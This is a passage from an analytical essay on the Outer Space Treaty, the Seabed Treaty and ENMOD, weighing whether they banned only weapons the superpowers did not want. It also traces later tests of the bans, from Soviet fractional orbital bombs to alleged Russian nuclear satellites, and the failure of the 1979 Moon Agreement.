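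France probably stayed out for so long because doing so did it little harm. In 1968 it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty while promising to behave exactly like the treaty's members, and according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of its parliament, it joined in 1992. By then France was clearly no longer refusing every nuclear treaty that the superpowers had led, but it still did not join the Seabed Treaty, presumably because few governments cared whether it did. This does not explain why France refused in the first place, since signing would also have done it little harm. The best explanation for the original refusal is that France was unwilling to endorse superpower agreements that left existing arsenals alone.

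### Did their absence weaken the treaties?

All three treaties could enter into force without France or China. Their absence still left a legal gap, because a state outside the Seabed Treaty can put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor without violating it and has no duty under it to answer questions about a suspicious object. France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are still outside that treaty. ENMOD also does not protect states that have not joined it.

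France and China's absence from the Seabed Treaty seems to have made little practical difference, since neither was known to be building the weapons it banned. By contrast, they stayed out of the test ban treaty while they were developing nuclear weapons, which allowed them to carry out tests that the treaty was meant to stop.

France did not take its seat on the Geneva committee, but it probably saw the revised seabed draft at the NATO Council in April 1970, before most of the committee did. It had kept its Council seat when it left NATO's integrated military organisation in 1966. China had no such access. If either country had later wanted to put the banned weapons on the seabed, the treaty's parties would have had to rely on diplomatic pressure or argue that the ban had become customary law. That argument would have been hard to make against France, which had said publicly why it rejected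 the treaty.

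## Did the treaties ban only what neither superpower wanted?

The seabed treaty came close to banning only what neither superpower wanted. The answer is less clear for space and weather warfare, where one of the two powers had tested or used something close to what the treaty banned. Under all three treaties, Washington and Moscow kept nearly every military system they were already using. Critics took this as proof that the bans were empty, but it is also some of the best evidence for agreeing on bans early.

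### The charge

Alva Myrdal led Sweden's delegation in Geneva until 1973. She was already criticising the two powers' control of nuclear policy in a paper she presented in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb in 1967, according to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*. She published her book *The Game of Disarmament* in 1976. According to a recollection published by Uppsala University (2026), she chose the title because disarmament was a game for the superpowers but deadly real for everyone else.

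Kruzel's review of *The Game of Disarmament* summarises Alva Myrdal's argument that the two governments conspired to keep the arms race going and adopted half-measures that gave "the illusion of progress" while the competition continued. According to the Kirkus review of the book, she called even their most important agreement, the 1972 SALT I accord on long-range missiles, "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". In Time's *Prizes* (1982), an article on her Nobel Peace Prize, she compares her years at the negotiating table to "a kind of occupational therapy".

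Applied to the three treaties, the charge rests on three claims:

- The banned weapons had little military value.
- The weapons and equipment that the two powers valued stayed lawful.
- The talks took the place of real disarmament.

The first two claims alone would have made the treaties pointless but harmless. Myrdal thought the treaties did harm, because governments could point to them when asked why they had not done more.

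### What the two powers had planned for space

The US Army's Project Horizon study of 1959 proposed a Moon base for about a dozen soldiers by the end of 1966. The government never funded the base, and gave the job of reaching the Moon to NASA, a civilian agency.

Orbital bombs were more practical than a lunar base, but they made poor weapons. A bomb in low orbit passes over a given target only at certain times, its owner cannot easily repair it, and the other side can track it. A ground-based missile can reach the same target in about half an hour, whenever its owner chooses. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said that either power could put nuclear weapons in orbit but that it was not a rational strategy. He added that the United States had no programme to do so.

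The Soviet position is harder to judge. While Soviet diplomats were negotiating the Outer Space Treaty, their country was testing a missile designed to fly part of an orbit before coming down on its target. The Soviet Union was therefore interested in a weapon close to the one the treaty banned.

### Missiles on the ocean floor

The charge fits the Seabed Treaty best. In the early 1960s, a US Navy group studying new ways to base missiles at sea considered unmanned silos drilled into the ocean floor, according to SIPRI. A 1966 report by the president's science advisers mentioned missiles on crawling vehicles. Engineers could probably have built both systems, but the Navy had given them up before serious talks on the seabed began.

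An enemy could have found and attacked a fixed silo on the seabed, and any visible effort to protect it would have attracted more attention. A silo system would have cost at least as much as missile submarines without their ability to move and hide. Vehicles crawling along the seabed would have met obstacles and stirred up sediment, and an enemy who found one could have destroyed it easily. SIPRI could think of only one remaining use for missiles stored on the seabed, reloading submarines during a nuclear war, and it doubted that anyone would need more missiles by then.

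A former assistant secretary of the Navy, Robert Morse, said much the same to the Senate on 24 July 1969, two months after the United States had tabled its draft. When Senator Pell, who later campaigned for the treaty on weather warfare, asked whether a ban on mobile seabed weapons would worry him, Morse said it would not. He said mobility was the great advantage of putting weapons at sea, so a ban on fixed ones alone might cover "something that doesn't have any value anyway". The final treaty also banned weapons that crawled along the seabed, but these had little value either.

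SIPRI concluded in September 1970 that the seabed treaty amounted to "the banning of something which does not exist" and which was unlikely to develop. It considered the Outer Space Treaty a much more important preventive measure.

The seabed ban probably looked less empty at the time than it does now, because people expected armies and industries to move onto the ocean floor quickly. In 1969 a US government commission recommended that the country build laboratories as deep as the Mid-Atlantic Ridge within 20 years, and a station at 20,000 feet before the end of the century. The Navy was considering a project called Rocksite, which would have put crews in tunnels beneath the seabed, where they would be much harder for an enemy to detect and destroy. Cheap tunnelling might also have removed one of the objections to seabed missile silos, although Rocksite itself was not a plan for missiles.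 Almost none of this happened, but a government in 1969 could not have known that.

### Weather as a weapon

ENMOD did restrict something the United States had done, which was to make rain over Indochina. But the results had been poor, and when the Nixon administration renounced climate modification in 1972, it included techniques that might later prove feasible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, environmental modification played no major part in military planning, although it might become dangerous if developed further.

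Kissinger also saw little military value in rain-making, so the United States evidently believed it was giving up little. The Senate later approved the treaty 98 to 0, which suggests that no branch of the armed forces had much to lose.

Jozef Goldblat, who had covered the seabed talks for SIPRI, made a similar criticism in 1982. The convention's examples included earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in climate. He argued that no rational commander would cause one, because the effects could not be confined to the enemy's side. He also complained that the convention did not ban more limited techniques. His criticism is fair for most of the list, but not for upsets in a region's ecological balance, which herbicides can cause, or for changes in rainfall, which a long cloud-seeding campaign might produce.

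### What the treaties left alone

The table lists the main exemptions and whether either superpower was using the system or technique when the treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Still lawful | In use at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Reconnaissance and other military satellites | Yes, by both |
| Outer Space Treaty | Ballistic missiles that pass through space | Yes, both had deployed them |
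| Outer Space Treaty | Conventional weapons in orbit | No |
| Seabed Treaty | Missile submarines, even when they rest on the bottom | Yes, by both |
| Seabed Treaty | Equipment for detecting submarines | Yes, by the United States; Soviet use uncertain |
| Seabed Treaty | Manned military stations and facilities that service nuclear-armed submarines | The United States was developing manned stations |
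| Seabed Treaty | Conventional weapons | Only mines |
| ENMOD | Clearing fog | Yes, by the United States |
| ENMOD | Small-scale rain-making | The United States had stopped in 1972 |
| ENMOD | Research and development | Yes, at least by the United States |

The US Navy had said what it wanted to protect before the seabed negotiations began. In October 1967, two months after Malta raised the subject at the UN, Assistant Secretary Robert Frosch told a law conference that any new rules should leave navies free to deploy strategic forces and warning devices, including devices on the ocean bottom. The treaty met all his conditions. In a May 1969 cable, the State Department assured American diplomats that the ban would not affect "such vital on-going activities as surveillance or deployment of missile submarines".

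In July 1968 Moscow proposed that submarines with nuclear missiles stay out of areas from which they could hit another party's territory, but its draft of March 1969 omitted this. The proposal would have restricted both superpowers, and the United States more, since it had the larger and more capable fleet of missile submarines. Moscow may therefore never have expected Washington to accept it.

SIPRI objected that it made little sense to treat the seabed separately from the water above it. The important military development was the spread of missile submarines into the deep ocean, along with the weapons designed to hunt them, and the treaty restricted neither. It did not even ban seabed facilities that would help those submarines operate.

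Some exemptions can reasonably be defended. The two powers could hardly have agreed on SALT I without reconnaissance satellites, which they used to count each other's missiles. Missile submarines are difficult to find, so a government that has them is under less pressure to fire first in a crisis. Kruzel says more generally that defence policy combines arms control with deployment, and that the aims of arms control can conflict. A measure that makes war less likely, for example, may make it more destructive if it comes. But the argument for keeping some submarines did not justify building more and more warheads. Myrdal (1982) answered in her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, that experts usually put the number of missiles needed for deterrence at about 400, and that everything beyond that had only added to instability.

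These defences also do not cover everything in the table. The Pentagon wanted to keep small-scale rain-making, although nobody needed it to verify a treaty or prevent a surprise attack.

### Did the talks replace real disarmament?

The Geneva committee could have worked on other drafts. In the summer of 1969 one delegate listed texts on the seabed, chemical and biological weapons, and underground nuclear tests, according to United Nations records. The committee finished the seabed treaty in 1970 and a convention on biological weapons in 1971. Governments did not conclude a ban on chemical weapons or a complete test ban until the 1990s, and the test ban has still not entered into force. As Myrdal would have predicted, governments dealt quickly with the subjects that mattered least to the two powers' arsenals.

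In the General Assembly's First Committee late in 1969, one delegate said that the Geneva committee's main task, general and complete disarmament, "remains unfulfilled", according to the United Nations record. The Assembly had repeatedly asked the Geneva committee to give priority to a complete nuclear test ban.

Washington's usual objection to a test ban was that small underground explosions were hard to detect without inspections, which Moscow resisted. Myrdal did not think this objection was decisive. She had persuaded Sweden to pay for a seismological station at Hagfors, which she said could monitor even the smallest underground tests. But she was assessing a project she had promoted, and detecting a small tremor is easier than proving that a bomb caused it. The Soviet Union did, however, accept inspections on its territory in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The New York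 Review of Books describes that acceptance as a political decision made at the highest level, and adds that many people would see the failed test-ban talks as a full justification of Myrdal's charge.

The American options paper of March 1969 listed less pressure for a complete test ban among the advantages of a seabed treaty. This is the strongest evidence that the treaties displaced work on more important subjects, since it shows that at least some officials valued the seabed talks partly because they could distract from a test ban.

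The seabed talks probably relieved the American and Soviet governments of some criticism without preventing a test ban that they would otherwise have agreed to. The Outer Space Treaty took no time from the Geneva disarmament committee because COPUOS negotiated it, and the committee had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it turned to the seabed. The committee had enough time for a test ban, but neither superpower wanted to stop testing.

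When other countries wanted broader limits, the two powers could also avoid a wider debate by sending the issue to the disarmament talks in Geneva, where they had the most control. In 1966 they had left the peaceful use of all outer space to those talks. A decade later, some states wanted the law-of-the-sea conference to deal with military uses of the ocean, and the great powers replied that this belonged to the CCD. One delegate objected that sending it there "would produce the same deadlock", according to the conference's United Nations record.

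Smaller states could sometimes act without the superpowers. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico, who shared the Nobel Prize with Myrdal, had led the negotiation of a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. Myrdal credits him with obtaining binding promises from the nuclear powers not to attack its members with nuclear weapons. She thought small countries could have more influence if they broke through the "wall of silence" that the great powers had built around the debate. Kruzel found her account of the superpowers one-sided but agreed that the non-aligned governments had deferred to them for too long.

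### The case for banning weapons early

The best reply to Myrdal is that a ban is easiest to agree before anyone has a programme to defend. Once a government starts building a weapon, officers' careers, company contracts and factories in legislators' districts depend on it, and the government may also come to rely on it in its war plans. In a cable of May 1969, the State Department gave this as the reason for acting quickly, warning that agreement might be much harder, "and perhaps not possible", once states had started to deploy weapons.

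The table of exemptions supports this. Neither power gave up a system in regular use, whether a satellite, a submarine, a listening device or a way of clearing fog from a runway. They probably would not have banned seabed missiles if the Navy had already installed some. For example, diplomats came too late to stop missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States first flight-tested them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, and SALT I did not restrict them.

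However, if states will ban only weapons they have not yet built, as this argument holds, they will often choose weapons they already have good reasons not to build. An early ban is valuable only if a state might otherwise have changed its mind and built the weapon.

A treaty can also help when neither side wants the weapon. Suppose that both governments would prefer to keep the seabed free of weapons, but neither is sure that the other would. Each may start a small programme as insurance. The other side's intelligence service discovers it, takes it as a sign of hostile plans and recommends a larger one. Both governments then spend money on something that neither wanted. A treaty can prevent this by letting both governments declare their intentions publicly, provided that cheating would be visible. Even modest verification may be enough, because neither side has a strong temptation to cheat.

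This account fits space quite well, because both powers could have orbited bombs and each knew it. It fits the seabed less well, because the US Navy had lost interest in seabed silos even without a Soviet promise. ENMOD offered limited reassurance, because it allowed research to continue and gave nobody a right to inspect that research.

A treaty also binds later governments. Nixon's 1972 statement on climate modification was only American policy, and another president could have reversed it without telling anyone. ENMOD turned part of that policy into an obligation and extended it to the Soviet Union. The effect is limited, because a government can leave most arms treaties. The US draft of the seabed treaty copied the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and an explanation. A government that wanted seabed missiles could have met both requirements,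 but it would have had to announce its plans to its rivals and defend them at home.

Supporters of the seabed treaty also hoped it would lead to broader ones. Purver, of the University of British Columbia, calls the treaty a "non-armament" measure against weapons of no great military value, but thinks it important as a first step towards demilitarising the seabed. SIPRI took this argument more seriously than the others, but doubted that the great powers would give up submarine detection before general disarmament had progressed further. It thought a ban on conventional seabed weapons more likely. Militaries had shown little interest in those weapons either, so such a ban would have been about as significant as the first treaty, and none has followed.

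### Telling a useful ban from an empty one

A successful early ban and an empty one look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody deploys the weapon. Government records could distinguish them if they showed that:

- a funded programme existed when the talks began, and the government ended it because of the treaty
- the armed forces fought to keep the option
- spending on insurance against the other side's programme fell after the treaty
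- a later government considered the weapon and rejected it partly because of the treaty.

The Seabed Treaty does badly on the first two tests. The U.S. Navy had already dropped its seabed missile projects, and nobody seems to have argued that the United States needed nuclear silos on the ocean floor. The Defense Department's main objections concerned inspection and the effect of a 12-mile limit on straits.

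ENMOD is a somewhat stronger example of a treaty that banned something a superpower wanted, because the Pentagon fought to keep fog clearing and tactical rain-making. The treaty's threshold protects most of what the Pentagon wanted, but the agreed definitions would probably rule out a rain-making campaign lasting a whole season. The Pentagon may therefore have lost an option it wanted to keep, although that option had not worked very well.

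Of the three treaties, the Outer Space Treaty is the most likely to have been a useful ban. Both powers had the rockets and the bombs, and the Soviet tests suggest some interest in combining them. But the United States had decided against orbital bombs several years before the treaty, and both governments had supported the 1963 UN resolution. The treaty may have made an existing decision more durable without causing it.

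Evidence for the other two tests is scarce, especially on the Soviet side, and showing that neither superpower wanted a weapon requires evidence from both.

### A comparison with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows why the missing Soviet evidence matters. It too was a Soviet-American compromise, and critics could have said that it banned something useless. In July 1969 a UN expert group reported on both chemical and biological weapons. According to SIPRI, the group found that some agents' effects might spread without limit and endanger the attacker as much as the victim, and that eliminating these weapons would not reduce any country's security. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, before the two powers had agreed on a treaty.

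The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by joining the convention. The Soviet Union signed it too, but then secretly built up a very large biological weapons programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme earlier.

The ban on biological weapons counts against Myrdal's charge, because one of the two powers wanted those weapons very much. It also weakens the case for early bans, since a treaty without inspections did not restrain a government that saw military value in the forbidden weapon. The seabed may therefore have stayed free of nuclear missiles mainly because nobody had much use for them there. Much of the case that Moscow had no interest in seabed missiles or weather warfare rests on its willingness to ban them, but that is weak evidence,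 because Moscow was equally willing to ban the biological weapons it wanted.

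## Have the bans held as technology and rivalry changed?

The bans have held in a narrow sense. There is no public evidence that any government has put a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the deep seabed since the treaties took effect, and nobody has proved a breach of ENMOD. But governments have come close to the limits, usually by doing something the texts do not quite cover. The most serious case was unresolved at the end of November 2026, when Russia was dismissing reports that it would soon launch a nuclear-armed satellite.

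### The Soviet bomb that left orbit early

On 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty entered into force, US defence secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), he explains that an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and then falls on its target, whereas a FOBS rocket put its payload into orbit about 100 miles up. A braking rocket fired roughly three minutes and 500 miles from the target, bringing the payload down before it completed an orbit.

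The low path could avoid some American early-warning radars. McNamara thought the Soviets wanted to destroy American bombers before they could take off, but the weapon would be much less accurate than an ordinary missile and carry a smaller warhead. The United States had rejected a similar system some years earlier. It was bringing into service new radars that would restore about 15 minutes of warning.

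Article IV forbids states "to place in orbit around the earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons. McNamara said the Soviets had agreed only to keep warheads out of "full orbit", so a fractional orbit was lawful, although the word "full" does not appear in the article. Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the president's space council, objected the next day. He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down before completing a circuit. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that State Department officials also argued that the treaty was not limited to full orbits, but the administration overruled them.

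Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, had a better reason for concluding that the Soviet Union had not violated the treaty. There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and the treaty does not ban developing or testing a system that could carry them. Keeny also thought the drafters had wanted to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat. The State Department went further in a telegram of 10 November, telling American diplomats that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would not complete an orbit, and that the treaty would not stop the United States from building its own FOBS.

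Welsh's reading fits the words of Article IV better, but the administration had other reasons to be lenient. The Space Review attributes the administration's position mainly to the need for Soviet help in finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* adds that the administration's reading also protected American weapons. One was Program 437, a nuclear-armed anti-satellite rocket that stayed on the ground and would have entered space only in a war. Under this reading, a state may own nuclear anti-satellite weapons as long as it does not keep them in orbit.

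The same article argues that Article IV would also allow a warhead to circle the Earth several times before attacking, if its owner launched it only in wartime. It presents this as an extension of McNamara's analysis, but McNamara had told reporters that sending the weapon around the Earth several times would violate the agreement.

The Soviet Union deployed the system in 1968 and eventually had 18 launchers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, Moscow claimed to comply with the letter of the treaty because the weapon would never complete an orbit. The two powers later banned fractional orbital missiles by name in SALT II, their 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This suggests they did not think Article IV already covered these missiles.

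The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments promised to observe it. The United States ended its commitment in 1986, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. By then the Soviet Union had retired its FOBS launchers.

### The Chinese test of 2021

In the summer of 2021 China reportedly sent a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can manoeuvre as it descends through the atmosphere, most of the way round the world on a fractional orbit. American officials described the flight as a weapon test, but China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

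Even if its account was right, Washington would have found it hard to call this a breach, because nobody had reported a nuclear warhead on board and the United States had said in 1967 that a fractional orbit was lawful. Nor could it invoke SALT II, since China had never been a party and the treaty had lapsed long before. The United States had shown similar restraint in March 2018, when President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, Sarmat, with an animation of it attacking by the southern route. The State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention Article IV.

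The Space Review concludes that Washington has given up a legal argument it might now want to use against Russia and China. That is probably true of unarmed tests, but flying a live warhead would be more controversial, because few other governments ever endorsed the view in the telegram that a warhead could lawfully fly a fractional orbit.

### The alleged Russian nuclear satellite

In February 2024 Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, warned publicly of a serious threat to national security. American officials then said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it would keep in orbit. They linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia denied the charge and said the satellite was scientific.

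The legal question is easier here than it was for FOBS. Russia would violate Article IV if it put a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon into a lasting orbit, even if the weapon's only targets were other satellites. But the treaty allows Russia to develop such a weapon on the ground and to orbit the satellite without a warhead. The German research institute SWP (2025) reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, although some American media say it carries a dummy warhead. A dummy would not breach the treaty, though it would be strong evidence of Russia's intentions.

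The United States and Japan tried to close part of this gap in April 2024. According to the Secure World Foundation, they brought a draft resolution with 65 co-sponsors to the UN Security Council. It affirmed the duty not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. The treaty does not forbid such development. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained.

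Russia argued that the Council should ban all weapons in space and proposed its own text, which failed in May. In 1966 the Soviet delegation had been content to leave that wider question for later. Russia's objection fit its recent diplomacy but does not explain why Russia could not also support the narrower promise.

The intelligence behind the American charge remains secret, and the public evidence has been mixed:

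- In April 2025 Taipei Times (2025) reported that American tracking companies had seen Cosmos 2553 apparently spinning out of control, so it might no longer have been working.
- That August Fortune (2025) described the weapon as not yet ready for deployment.
- In April 2026 the head of US Space Command, General Stephen Whiting, said the Russians were "thinking about" putting one in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026).
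- The Defense Intelligence Agency, in a report current to July 2026, said that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons* summarises its findings.

German media reported in November 2026 that NATO countries had received intelligence about a possible launch of a Russian nuclear-armed satellite within 60 days. Chancellor Friedrich Merz would neither confirm nor deny this, according to UNN's *NATO chief vows defence against space threat after Russian nuclear satellite reports* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026) covered the Kremlin's denial on 23 November. On 29 November, IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026) noted that the reports did not establish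 that Russia had deployed such a weapon.

If Russia did launch one, proving it would be difficult. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. The Johnson administration replied that this hardly mattered, because one bomb would not upset the strategic balance and nobody could hide the large number needed for an attack. That reasoning made sense for bombs aimed at some 40 American bomber bases, but it does not work for a weapon aimed at satellites, since the Defense Intelligence Agency thinks one such weapon could disable thousands of them.

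### Missile defences in orbit

Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that President Donald Trump announced in 2025, is to include interceptors based in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows them because they would not carry nuclear warheads. In June 1967, after press reports that the Pentagon was considering putting nuclear interceptors in orbit, the State Department advised internally that these would break the treaty even if they were purely defensive, because nobody could distinguish them from offensive bombs.

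A harder case arose in the 1980s with Excalibur, a project in the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme that would have used a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray lasers. The Space Review argues that it could have complied with Article IV if the device had stayed on a missile until war began. The same argument protected FOBS, and it makes a weapon's legality depend heavily on where a state keeps it before use.

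Lawful interceptors could still give other states a reason to break the ban. FPRI's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) argues that Golden Dome gives Russian planners a stronger incentive to use nuclear weapons in orbit, because one explosion could destroy many interceptors and tracking satellites at once. SIPRI expects the space-based layer to make arms control harder and to encourage China and Russia to build similar systems. In 1967, McNamara similarly explained FOBS as a Soviet reaction to the American bomber force. But the American allegations against Russia predate Golden Dome, so the programme cannot be the original motive for the alleged conduct.

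Conventional weapons could do some of the same damage. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) discusses intelligence reports of a Russian weapon that would scatter hundreds of thousands of dense pellets across an orbit to disable many satellites at once. Article IV would cover it only if it counted as a weapon of mass destruction, a term the treaty does not define. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had "orbital weapons for controlling space", but did not describe them.

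### Missiles and sabotage on the seabed

Press reports since the 2010s have described a Russian ballistic missile called Skif, which a submarine would lay on the seabed, where it would wait for a command to launch. Russia would violate the Seabed Treaty if it placed a nuclear-armed Skif more than 12 miles from its coast. The treaty also bans launching installations designed for such weapons, so the installation could be unlawful even without a warhead. There is no public evidence that Russia has deployed one beyond the limit.

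The reported activity may be legal. The treaty does not forbid developing the missile, and a state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed inside its own 12-mile zone. At least one reported test was in the White Sea, most of which Moscow treats as internal waters. American officials worried about these waters in 1969. A long-range missile could probably reach its targets from there, so Russia might gain little by placing it farther out.

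SALT II would have closed this gap by banning seabed launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles, including launchers on the beds of internal waters, but that ban was lost with the treaty.

Most seabed warfare today does not involve nuclear weapons. Submarine cables carry most international data traffic, and pipelines and power cables have become military targets because they are valuable and hard to guard. In September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic. Whoever was responsible, the Seabed Treaty did not apply because the attack used conventional explosives.

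Navies have reacted by preparing to work on the seabed, to protect their own infrastructure and potentially to threaten others'. France, which is outside the treaty, published a seabed warfare strategy in February 2022. The United States plans to equip some future Virginia-class submarines for seabed operations, and analysts think the Russian submarine *Losharik* can carry them out. None of this violates the treaty, which commits its parties to continue negotiating to prevent an arms race on the seabed, but they have not agreed on any limits that would cover such preparations.

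States have therefore stayed within the treaty's terms partly because those terms are so narrow. Mexico's proposal to ban military installations on continental shelves would have covered some of this equipment, but it would not have stopped a ship from dragging its anchor across a cable.

### Herbicides and the 1992 agreement

After the Gulf War, ENMOD's members again faced the question of whether the convention covered simple methods. In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait and released large amounts of oil into the Gulf. Kuwait was a party to ENMOD, but Iraq had only signed it, so Iraq was not bound as a party. Lawyers also disagreed about whether burning oil wells manipulated a natural process or only damaged the environment.

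The parties did not settle that wider question at their review conference in Geneva in September 1992, but they agreed that hostile use of herbicides violates the convention if it upsets a region's ecological balance, has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and is the means of harming another party. This largely confirmed what the American delegate had said in 1976.

The agreement also matters for other methods. In international law, the parties' later agreement about what a treaty means is a guide to interpreting it. If spraying plants with herbicide can be an environmental modification technique, a technique does not have to be scientifically advanced. Those who favour a broad reading add that delegates in 1975 and 1976 had discussed burning forests and diverting rivers. Others still think ENMOD covers only attacks that use natural forces to do the damage. They can answer that the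 parties decided specifically about herbicides and did not extend that decision to fire or explosives.

The 1992 agreement is a useful clarification but weak evidence that the ban has restrained states. The United States had already renounced first use of herbicides in war, with exceptions, before ENMOD was finished, and no large military spraying campaign against another party has since tested the rule.

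### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam, on the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine, collapsed on 6 June 2023. Russian forces had controlled it since 2022. The flood covered about 600 square kilometres, by the regional governor's estimate, and killed people on both banks. The collapse also drained a reservoir that farms and towns relied on. Ukraine accused Russia of blowing up the dam, while Russia blamed Ukrainian attacks.

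Both countries are parties to ENMOD, and the scale of the flood probably meets the convention's threshold. Whether anyone broke the convention depends on several other facts:

- **Responsibility.** An accuser would have to show who caused the collapse. Russian control of the dam, and signs of an explosion inside it, point towards Russia, but no international court has decided the matter.
- **Intent.** Article II requires deliberate manipulation. If earlier damage and neglect made the dam fail, Russia might be responsible under other rules, but it would be difficult to call the flood an environmental modification technique.
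- **Purpose.** If Russia released the water to flood Ukrainian positions or towns, the flood was the means of harm. If it wanted only to destroy the road across the dam, it could argue that the flood was incidental, though that would be hard to believe of anyone who knew how much water lay behind it.
- **The method.** On a narrow reading, a breach made with explosives is not a technique for manipulating natural processes. On a broad one it is, because the river's own force does the damage.
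- **The victim.** ENMOD protects other parties. If Ukraine had destroyed the dam, most of the harm would have been to its own territory, and only the harm to Russia could count.

If Russia deliberately destroyed the dam to cause the flood, there would therefore be a strong case that it violated ENMOD under the broad reading, and a plausible one even for lawyers who insist that nature must be the weapon. Ukrainian prosecutors opened an ecocide investigation under national law. No party is publicly known to have called ENMOD's committee of experts to examine the collapse, and Russia could veto any action in the Security Council. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a more direct basis for a complaint because it has a rule specifically about attacks on dams.

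### Restraint or lack of interest?

The alleged Russian satellite is the best test of whether any of these bans can restrain a government that wants to do what they forbid. Russia relies less on low orbits than the United States does, so it may see an advantage in threatening every satellite there. A launch would show that the ban had failed when it mattered most. Russia could lawfully leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, but it has not done so.

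If Russia never launches the weapon, the treaty may not be the reason. The weapon may not work, and both Russia and China would lose satellites if Russia used it. Better evidence that the treaty restrained Russia would be a finished weapon kept on the ground, together with records showing that Russian leaders had worried about the legal or diplomatic consequences of a breach.

FOBS is weaker evidence that the treaty restrained the Soviet Union, which could get the surprise it wanted without leaving a bomb in orbit. McNamara said extra orbits would only give more warning and expose the weapon to attack. The treaty also did not stop Moscow from deploying a weapon close to the limit. A Skif in Russian coastal waters would be similarly ambiguous evidence, since Russia might put it there even without a treaty because it would be easier to protect than in the open ocean.

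## Why did the 1979 Moon Agreement fail to win over the space powers?

The Moon Agreement failed mainly because neither space power would accept its promise about mining as binding. It added detail to the Outer Space Treaty's rules for the Moon and declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, as Malta had proposed for the seabed. The Soviet Union submitted one of the first drafts, the United States shaped the rules on resources, and both governments approved the final text in 1979. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) is therefore misleading when it says that conditions in COPUOS allowed adoption "even without superpower support". But the two powers never agreed on a draft between themselves, which they had done for ENMOD, and neither signed the agreement afterwards.

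### An Argentine draft and a Soviet one

The Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon but has no rules on mining it. Argentina's delegate, Aldo Cocca, told the Legal Subcommittee in 1967, some months before Malta's speech on the seabed, that space was the common property of mankind. According to Marboe's *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* (2019), Argentina submitted a draft agreement on 23 June 1970 that dealt only with natural resources. The draft called these resources the common heritage of all mankind and proposed separate rules for materials used on the Moon and materials brought to Earth. States would consider both the needs of developing countries and the rights of whoever did the work when sharing the benefits. The United States, Egypt and India supported the draft.

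In June 1971 Gromyko sent the UN a Soviet draft, which covered the Moon but no other celestial body. Much of it concerned military matters. It banned the use of force on the Moon and the use of the Moon to threaten the Earth. No state could own the surface or the subsoil. The draft did not mention common heritage and had no rules on commercial mining.

The Legal Subcommittee worked quickly at first. In spring 1972 it approved a preamble and 21 articles, with square brackets around the disputed passages. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1972) commended both the Soviet and the Argentine drafts and named three main disputes, over scope, advance notice and resources. All three were still unresolved in spring 1979.

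### Scope, notice and resources

The United States wanted the treaty to cover other celestial bodies because robotic missions to Mars and Venus were becoming realistic. The Soviet Union wanted to settle the rules for the Moon first, and Japan thought states knew too little about the other bodies. In 1966, the Soviet Union had wanted the broader treaty.

In 1972 the United States also proposed that states give the Secretary-General and the scientific community 60 days' notice of any mission to a celestial body. It argued that notice would keep missions from interfering with one another. The proposal failed after the Soviet Union opposed it, as it had opposed compulsory reporting in 1966. Under the final text, states report on a mission only after launch, and only to the extent "feasible and practicable".

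The dispute over resources was harder because there were three positions:

- **The Soviet Union** rejected common heritage altogether. Fukushima and Akiyama cite a Soviet paper of 1973, which argued that "heritage" did not exist as a term in Soviet civil law and could have only a philosophical meaning. Moscow also refused to transfer ideas from the law of the sea to space. It preferred the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind", which describes the exploration and use of space and does not say who owns anything.
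- **Developing countries** wanted the same system that they were seeking for the deep seabed, with an international authority acting for mankind. In 1973 India argued that nobody should exploit lunar resources except under an agreed international regime.
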